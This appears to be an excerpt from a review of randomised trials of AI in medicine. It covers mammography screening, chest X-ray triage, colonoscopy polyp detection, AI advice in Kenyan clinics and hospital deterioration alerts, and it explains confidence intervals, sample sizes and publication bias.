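Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, usually every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists read each one. Breast radiologists are scarce, so the MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers.

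In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with low scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. The women would have noticed no difference, because the software was used only after the X-ray.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, roughly nine in ten mammograms had a single reader.

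| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Specificity was the same in both groups, so the AI group found the extra cancers without raising more false alarms.

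The trial cannot show whether the software's marks or its scores helped radiologists find more cancers. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, or radiologists may have read more carefully when they knew a mammogram had a high score. A hospital that used only the scores might save as much time but find fewer extra cancers.

Results elsewhere suggest that the gain in detection varies. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support raised detection by 14%. The reviewers advise against averaging the results because the software had a different role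 in each study.

MASAI also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

### Interval cancers as an outcome

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screen that did not find it. Some were visible on the mammogram but the reader missed them, while others grew quickly after a mammogram that showed no sign of cancer. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening because they tend to be larger or more aggressive (RSNA, *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer*, 2025).

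A fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit than a rise in cancers found. Catching dangerous tumours early raises the number found, but so does overdiagnosis. Interval cancers become rarer only if screening catches tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed within about two years.

Overdiagnosed tumours raise sensitivity just as much as dangerous ones, because the researchers calculated it as the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers in the AI group, with 82 interval cancers afterwards, and 264 in the other group, with 93 afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%, well above the other group's 73.8%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

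#### Is the 12% reduction real?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, because its first aim was to check that less reading by radiologists would not lead to many more missed cancers. The researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if the results ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with usual reading.

The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below the limit of 1.20, so AI narrowly passed.

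The trial did not establish a 12% reduction in interval cancers, although news coverage often presented the 0.88 that way. Science Media Centre Spain's summary, for example, reports that AI "achieved" this reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

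A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. It had 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, 38 larger ones compared with 48, and 43 of the faster-growing subtypes compared with 59. All three differences favor AI, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. Even the widest gap, 43 against 59, would appear about one time in ten if AI made no difference.

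#### The other extra cancers

Radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest consists of cancers that would have been found at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, or would never have caused trouble.

In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel took the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The sensitivity results lend this some support, since sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, a common source of overdiagnosis. But a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to matter. Later screening rounds would be a better test, because if AI only brings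 diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time.

Nobody has yet compared breast cancer deaths in the two groups, and MASAI is probably too small to reveal a difference. If AI did prevent those 11 interval cancers, and half of the women would have died of them, that would mean five or six fewer deaths among 53,000 women, several years after the trial. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

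The trial is still a good basis for decisions about staffing. A screening programme that uses two readers can save radiologists a lot of time with this method, and its managers can be fairly confident that interval cancers will not rise by more than about a fifth. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI this way, according to Lund University. A programme that uses one reader has less time to save, so its case for adopting AI would depend more on the gain in detection.

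### Moving suspicious chest X-rays up the queue

When a family doctor in England sends someone for a chest X-ray, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer usually reports on it after the patient has gone home. If the report raises suspicion of lung cancer, the patient needs a CT scan, which gives a much more detailed picture. The NHS standard is to do that scan within 72 hours of the X-ray, ideally on the same day.

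The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by putting suspicious X-rays at the front of the queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five NHS hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software called qXR sent an alert whenever it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report on that X-ray first. On the other days, staff reported on X-rays in the usual order.

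The table combines their results with figures from an announcement by the research centre at University College London Hospitals (UCLH BRC), *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*.

| Median time from X-ray to | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Fast-tracked CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
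| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but none of the later steps was clearly faster. Doctors also diagnosed patients' cancers at similar stages.

The typical CT scan came later than the typical cancer diagnosis because the two rows cover different people. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in only 558 patients, while the researchers counted 13,347 CT scans, most of them more than two weeks after the X-ray. Many of those scans were probably not urgent.

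The result is more certain for the time to a CT scan than for the time to diagnosis. The confidence interval for the time to a scan excludes an improvement of more than 7%. The interval for the time to diagnosis, which is based on far fewer patients, runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. AI could therefore still shorten the time to diagnosis by several days for people with lung cancer, though the other results give no evidence that it does.

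#### Where the time goes

Patients waited more than six weeks for a diagnosis. If every later step had moved forward by the 13 hours saved, they would have had it about half a day sooner. Even an instant report would have removed only about two days from the wait.

A faster report could do more only if it changed what happened next, such as by prompting a CT scan before the patient went home. The trial's designers hoped for this. According to ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to* (2023), on alert days staff could ask patients to wait while a radiographer checked the X-ray, then send them for a scan that day if possible. Same-day scans were rarely possible, with only 172 across both groups and 477 scans within 72 hours of the X-ray.

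Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH BRC that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next": telling the patient, finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot, and holding the meeting where specialists agree on a diagnosis and treatment. Prioritising an X-ray for reading does not help much if the patient then has a long wait for these later steps.

#### The queue and the reading

LungIMPACT randomised only the timing of the AI's alert, so it did not test whether AI helps radiologists find lung cancer. According to the ISRCTN registration, the software read every X-ray in both groups, and the person writing the report could always see its result. If the AI helped staff notice more cancers, it did so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

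Woznitza and colleagues therefore advise against using AI to reorder the queue for these X-rays in the NHS, but not against AI reading in general. A hospital with spare CT appointments might benefit more from an early alert than these five trusts did.

### Cancers that the software flagged and the report missed

Among patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the software's reading of the X-ray and the radiology report were both abnormal, and 177 days when both were normal.

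For 53 of the 558 patients, the software flagged the X-ray but the report did not identify an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days. UCLH BRC reports that the researchers want these cases investigated urgently, because doctors could have diagnosed some of them at an earlier stage.

The software's result was available when staff wrote those 53 reports, so providing it was not enough. Some staff may have looked at the flag and rejected it, as radiologists in experiments often reject correct advice, and others may not have looked at it.

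Acting on the flags would not necessarily have saved each of these patients two months. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist notice is probably larger and more obvious, and patients with such cancers may also have clearer symptoms, so they would move through care faster anyway. The software may also have flagged something other than the cancer.

Rejecting a flag is also usually right. The software and the report differed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total, or more than 500 for each of the 53 cancers. In some of these cases, the report described something that the software had not flagged. Still, sending everyone with a disputed X-ray for a CT scan would overwhelm a service already short of appointments.

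Expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of the disputed X-rays, about a quarter. That suggests a compromise in which a second person reviews the X-ray whenever the software and the first reader disagree. These reviews take skilled staff time, and the trial did not measure whether they lead to earlier diagnosis.

#### The proposed redesign

The researchers recommend that every AI alert should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a "downstream bundle of investigations", according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Staff would book the CT scan, the clinical review and the specialist referral before the patient left the department. The researchers acknowledge that this would take money and people as well as software.

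Nobody has yet tested this plan in a trial. A trial should give the comparison group the same rapid bookings without AI, because a radiographer who spots a suspicious shadow could also trigger them, and most of the benefit might come from the bookings. Woznitza and colleagues similarly ask future researchers to separate the effect of changing the pathway from the effect of AI.

### More polyps in colonoscopy

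The kind of AI used in the Polish study described earlier marks possible polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel, during a colonoscopy. The doctor checks whether each marked area is a polyp and can remove any polyp immediately. Some polyps, including adenomas, can turn into cancer.

Researchers have studied computer-assisted detection in colonoscopy in more randomised trials than almost any other use of AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy reports the combined results of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025).

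| Share of patients with at least one | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp of any kind | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| Adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Advanced growth, more likely to become cancer | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Polyp with little or no potential to become cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% |

With AI, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, rose by eight percentage points. In studies where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, doctors missed 35% of adenomas in the first examination without AI and 16% with it. Examinations with AI took about half a minute longer.

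Detection of advanced growths increased by only about one percentage point. The increase is statistically significant across all the trials combined, but no single product has shown a clear increase. Results also vary between settings. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial of 497 patients examined by experienced doctors in Europe and Canada, reported an adenoma detection rate of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it.

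#### From adenomas to cancer

None of the 44 trials measured whether fewer patients developed or died of bowel cancer. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) also found no evidence on either outcome in the 43 studies of detection software they reviewed for *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*.

In its place, the ESGE used a computer model that simulated 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years after screening. The model predicted 71 bowel cancers per 10,000 people with AI and 82 without it, and 13 deaths compared with 15. It also predicted that 635 more people per 10,000 would need repeat colonoscopies, because doctors usually monitor patients more closely after finding adenomas. That is about 58 extra people under surveillance for each cancer prevented.

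The predicted benefit rests on an older finding that patients whose doctors have high adenoma detection rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. The model assumes that a rise in the rate due to AI has the same effect. Clinical experts questioned this assumption in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for the NHS from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The older evidence predates AI, when doctors probably raised their rates through better technique that brought more of the bowel into view, whereas software can only mark what the camera already shows.

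The experts also pointed out that most of the extra polyps are tiny, and that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. Doctors are less likely to miss large adenomas, which matter most, so AI can help less with finding them.

The opposing case is reasonable. Large adenomas start out small, so removing a small one may prevent a cancer many years later, possibly beyond the ten years the model covers. Software also doesn't get tired, and it may help the doctors who miss the most.

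A Taiwanese trial illustrates both arguments. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,356 patients at four hospitals that were already good at finding adenomas. Doctors using AI found more adenomas of 5 millimetres or less (0.91 per patient, compared with 0.75 without it), but they did not find a larger number of advanced adenomas. Less experienced doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 58.0% with AI and 47.9% without it, while senior doctors' rates showed no clear difference.

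The trial also suggests part of the harm depends on follow-up rules. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of the AI group would need another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the other group. Under European guidelines, which recommend a three-year follow-up only for more serious findings, the shares would be almost equal, at 18.4% and 17.9%. A health service could therefore avoid some of the extra colonoscopies by not recalling people early for one or two tiny adenomas.

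### Different advice from the same evidence

Expert panels have given four different answers to the question of whether doctors should use this software.

| Panel | Advice |
|---|---|
| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), 2025 | No recommendation for or against |
| BMJ guideline panel, 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use |
| ESGE, 2025 | Weak recommendation in favour, for screening and surveillance |
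| NICE, 2026 | Hospitals may use six named products for four years while the makers gather evidence |

The first three panels used the same evidence but disagreed about what to do when a benefit is small and uncertain and the burdens are likely. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the AGA and the BMJ's guideline project collaborated on the evidence review, and the ESGE panel used the BMJ panel's evidence.

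In Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues' *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), the BMJ panel gave more weight to the burdens. It expected many patients to face extra colonoscopies, with little or no effect on deaths. Most of the ESGE panel thought well-informed patients would accept those burdens for a chance of avoiding cancer. The ESGE vote was 13 to 6, so its members disagreed much as the two panels did.

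The makeup of each panel may have mattered. The ESGE chose its panel members for their expertise in colonoscopy, and those with a financial interest in the products could not vote. The BMJ panel included three patients and seven specialists in research methods as well as clinicians. Neither panel had much evidence about what patients prefer, because the BMJ panel found no relevant studies that asked patients about this software.

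A weak recommendation, whether for or against, means that sensible patients could choose differently, so the BMJ and ESGE panels' recommendations differ less in practice than they appear to. Under either one, a patient who dreads repeat colonoscopies could decline the software, and one who fears cancer more could ask for it.

In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against these systems. It accepts adenoma detection as an important surrogate outcome but considers the evidence on cancer and deaths too uncertain. It plans to revisit the question when better studies appear.

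NICE also had to consider cost. In an economic model, most of the products saved a little money and slightly improved health, but each had only about a 50% chance of being good value. NICE allowed temporary use without waiting for better evidence, on condition that the makers arrange studies of which polyps the software finds, how patients' care changes and how many cancers appear after colonoscopy. This gives patients early access to a possible benefit, although hospitals may find it hard to give up equipment they have paid for if the results disappoint.

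### Why the results differ

In Sweden, the service was short of radiologists' time, and the software reduced how much of it was needed. Women with suspicious mammograms then went on to an existing assessment service, and the number of false alarms did not rise. In England, reporting took about two days of a six-week wait, and the other steps did not change.

Faster results probably helped in the eye-screening trials in Rwanda and Tanzania partly because patients were still in the clinic to hear them. In LungIMPACT, the typical report still took 34 hours, by which time the patient was at home. Saving hours helps much more if patients get the result before they leave.

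Colonoscopy has no such gap between finding and acting, because the doctor removes the polyp during the same examination. The value of finding extra polyps is in doubt, however, because nearly all polyps under 5 millimetres would have stayed harmless, whereas a breast cancer found early would have had a fair chance of doing harm.

The outcomes also take different lengths of time to appear. MASAI could count interval cancers after two years. A trial to confirm the bowel cancer model's prediction would need ten years of follow-up and roughly 100,000 people in each group, nearly twice MASAI's total enrolment in all. NICE's four years may be long enough to count cancers that doctors missed during a colonoscopy, but probably too short to show whether removing a tiny polyp prevented a cancer.

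## What do trials of AI alerts and AI advice show about outcomes?

In a Kenyan trial with nearly 10,000 patients, independent doctors judged that AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed in too few patients for the trial to show whether they did better with the advice. Hospital patients are sicker, so trials there can compare deaths. In two large randomised trials, fewer patients died when hospital staff received AI warnings, while a much smaller trial found no clear effect. Reviews usually find that most AI trials favour AI, but many of those trials measured something other than patients' health.

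### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its AI Consult software works inside the electronic medical record. As the officer types, GPT-4o checks the notes and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the notes or ignore it.

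*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use a record system with AI Consult and 51 to use the same system without it. Patients did not know which group their clinician was in.

Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

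| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Went into hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients treated correctly, including those who needed no antibiotics | 42% | 46% |
| Started treatment after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 17% | 24% |

All these differences could be due to chance.

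The notes improved much more clearly. The physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the reviewers did not know whether the clinician had used AI. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than what they did. The results for fever and high blood pressure, where the researchers looked at specific treatments, partly support that reading.

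Clinicians also often did not follow the advice fully. The physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

### How the raw and adjusted results differ

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

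The adjustment mattered because the researchers had randomised clinicians rather than patients, which left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across the clinics. In Kawangware, clinicians with AI saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, they saw 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, a raw comparison partly reflects which clinics the patients attended. The invented figures below show how clinicians with AI can have better results at each of two clinics but worse results overall.

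| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is still the fairer comparison.

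### Why the trial could not settle the question

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. AI is therefore unlikely to have halved treatment failures in the trial, but the result is compatible with a useful reduction, no effect or a small increase. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The width of that range depends mainly on how many failures occurred. A standard formula gives the number of patients that a trial needs in each group:

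n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of patients who have the outcome without AI, and p₂ is the share who have it with AI. The 7.85 follows from the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of finding one if AI has no effect.

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The sample-size formula gives about 2,300 patients per group (7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001). Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The researchers therefore allowed for 50% more patients, and for losing touch with 10%. That makes about 7,700 patients across both groups, and they aimed for 9,000.

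The next table makes the same allowances for other outcomes.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients per group (formula) | Total with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, 23% lower | 2.0% | 1.54% | 12,900 | 43,000 |
| A common outcome, 23% lower | 20% | 15.4% | 1,100 | 3,600 |
| Hospital admission or death, 25% lower | 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 | 182,000 |

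Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the sample-size formula squares the difference. If the outcome is ten times rarer, the trial needs about ten times as many patients, or slightly more. If AI really reduced treatment failures by 23%, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would have had only about a 30% chance of showing it.

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. That figure probably refers to serious events, because the published paper estimates that more than 100,000 patients would be needed for rare events such as hospital admission and death. Confirming a 23% fall in treatment failures would take far fewer people, but still more than four times as many as took part.

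A trial shows that a tool has little or no benefit when the trial's confidence interval excludes every improvement large enough to matter. LungIMPACT came close to showing this for the time to a CT scan, because it ruled out an improvement of more than 7%. The Kenyan trial could not rule out an improvement of 40%.

### Why better advice may barely change outcomes

Even a much larger trial might find only a small effect. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. A patient with a cold recovers whether or not the notes are complete. Penda also audits its clinicians' work regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic.

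Two weeks is a short time to see a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the baby home and his cold had cleared up, a phone call 14 days later might well have recorded a successful visit. Treatment for high blood pressure also has a delayed benefit, since it prevents strokes years later. Patients have to start it first, and fewer than a quarter of those newly diagnosed in the trial did.

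The argument for using AI Consult anyway is that it costs only about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. The 4 cents covers only the use of GPT-4o, not installing and maintaining the software. The trial also found no sign of harm, although Agweyu and colleagues say that it was too small to detect rare harms. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

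### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital alert systems estimate which patients are about to get worse. They can save a life only if a nurse or doctor goes to the patient and has an effective treatment to offer. The table separates the randomised trials from the others.

| Where | Randomised? | What staff received | Result with alerts | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals in Taiwan | Yes, by patient | Warning of a high-risk heart tracing | 3.6% died within 90 days | 4.3% |
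| 74 US hospital units | Yes, by unit | Hourly risk score based on nurses' records | 0.55% died in hospital | 0.95% |
| Eight units at one US hospital | Yes | Alerts sent to a rapid response team | 17.8% moved to intensive care | 18.2% |
| 11 US hospitals | No, before and after | Alerts sent to a rapid response team | 18.6% of high-risk patients died | 23.1% |
| Wards in Korea | No | Warnings of cardiac arrest | 1.06% had a cardiac arrest | 2.07% |

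#### Heart tracings in Taiwan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used AI to estimate from each ECG how likely the patient was to die. If the risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, the software sent the patient's doctor a report and a warning. About one in ten of the hospital patients had a risk that high.

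The trial included 15,965 patients, and the percentages work out to about 287 deaths with alerts and 343 without them, or roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients. The relative reduction was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the reduction was 31%. These patients also received more intensive care when their doctor got a warning, which may explain why fewer of them died.

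A more dramatic result is less reliable because it rests on few deaths. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% died of heart disease with alerts and 2.4% without them. If a tenth of the patients were in this group, that is roughly 2 deaths with alerts and 19 without. That difference of 17 would be less than a third of the overall difference in deaths, so most of the benefit, if it is real, came from preventing other deaths. In the comparison group, a high-risk ECG was also associated with death from sepsis and cancer, so the alert may have worked as a general sign that a patient was very ill. Lin and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs explaining.

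Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main aim. The Taiwanese trial needs repeating elsewhere, preferably by researchers with no stake in the software, since several members of the original team could earn money from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

#### Making nurses' concern visible

The American trial of 74 units tested a system called CONCERN. Nurses often check a patient more frequently when something seems wrong, even before the patient's blood pressure or pulse changes much. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN detects this pattern from the timing and frequency of nurses' assessments and turns it into a risk score that the whole care team can see.

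Across about 60,000 admissions, units with CONCERN had one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patients in those units also went home sooner. Warning systems based on physical measurements have had mixed results, according to the same summary. CONCERN may do better because the nurse at the bedside has already noticed a problem, and the score helps get a doctor's attention.

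#### Accurate scores and small trials

Researchers at the University of Virginia displayed a continuously updated estimate of patients' risk, based on heart monitors and other data. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a randomised trial in heart patients outside intensive care. *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, a summary from AONL, an organisation of nursing leaders, appears to cover the same trial. It reports that the tool accurately predicted which patients would get worse, in more than 10,400 hospital visits. This finding is about the score's accuracy and does not show that displaying the score helped patients.

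Sending alerts directly to people whose job is to respond seems more promising, but there is little randomised evidence on it. Kollef and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent alerts about some patients to a rapid response team, which assesses patients in sudden decline, and hid the alerts about the others. Almost the same share of each group moved to intensive care.

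With 571 patients, the trial could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a fall in transfers to intensive care from 18% to 10%. Transfers are also hard to interpret, because a good alert might prevent some by getting patients treated on the ward and cause others by revealing that a patient needs intensive care.

#### A response team summoned automatically

The study of 11 hospitals, by Nahass and colleagues (2026), was much larger. The software recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age, and notified the response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the team responded during 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays after the system was introduced, up from 25.3% before. Staff evidently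 acted on the alerts, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Deaths among these patients fell by 4.5 percentage points. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care over the same period could explain part of the fall. The odds of death were 24% lower when calculated from the raw figures, but 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. This suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with, and adjustment can't capture every such difference.

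The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the medical record, so the study cannot isolate the effect of notifying the team. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Randomising hospitals to receive the training with or without the automatic alerts would test his claim.

#### When acting on the alert defines the groups

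*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, compared patients whose alert led to a reassessment or treatment within 24 hours with patients whose alert did not. Each group had about half of the 2,906 patients with alerts, and cardiac arrests were half as common in the group that was reassessed or treated. This looks like direct evidence that acting on alerts helps.

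But staff decided which alerts to act on, and they may have passed over dying patients whom more treatment would not have helped. Also, a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would presumably be counted among those whose alerts went unanswered. This would make a prompt response look protective even if it had no effect.

A randomised trial should give a better answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for one at several Korean hospitals. In its stepped-wedge design, sites get the alerts in random order, and researchers compare sites that have the alerts with sites still waiting for them.

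### What counting trials can show

The share of trials in which medical AI succeeds varies widely between reviews. In a 2024 scoping review by Han and colleagues, 70 of 86 randomised trials (81%) favoured AI on their primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen by the researchers. An earlier review, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, covered 65 trials up to October 2020 and found no clinical benefit in nearly 40% of them. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 trials, 77% of which favoured AI. The review by van de Sande and colleagues described earlier, which covered only decision support outside imaging, found a significant improvement in only about half.

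The reviews' results differ partly because they counted different things. Of the 65 trials in the earliest review, 37 tested traditional statistical tools and only 11 tested deep learning, the method behind most current image-reading software. That review's 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often current AI fails.

#### The choice of endpoint

Topol writes that most of the 88 trials he and his colleagues reviewed measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp or an abnormal mammogram. A high success rate on these surrogate outcomes mainly shows that AI often does the immediate job its makers designed it for.

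The same trial can also look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which software identified people at high risk of an irregular heartbeat, who were then offered a test. Doctors diagnosed a heart rhythm problem in 5.6% of the high-risk people in the AI group and 4.9% of those in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those in the AI group who took the test, the rate was 9.4%, about twice that in the comparison group.

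The first comparison keeps the randomised groups intact and estimates what a health service would gain by offering the test. The second leaves out everyone who did not take the test, and those who took it may have had more symptoms or worried more about their hearts.

#### Small trials at single sites

About half of the 65 trials were each run at a single site. A hospital that tests its own software often has enthusiastic staff and developers nearby to fix problems. Its patients may also resemble the ones whose records trained the system. A good result there may not carry over to a hospital that buys the product.

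Some of the trials that found no benefit may have missed a real one because they were small. The median trial in that review had 435 patients. When an outcome affects 20% of people, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a reduction of about half. Counting trials by whether they found a benefit would group the Kenyan trial with a trial of a useless tool.

*The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that only about a fifth of the trials Lam and colleagues examined were at low risk of bias, and that 18% had too few patients for their purpose.

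#### Trials that nobody published

Publication bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be published. Suppose researchers complete 150 trials, and 80 of them favour AI. If journals publish 90% of those 80 but only half of the other 70, readers will see 72 favourable trials and 35 others. About 67% of the published trials will favour AI, compared with 53% of all the completed trials.

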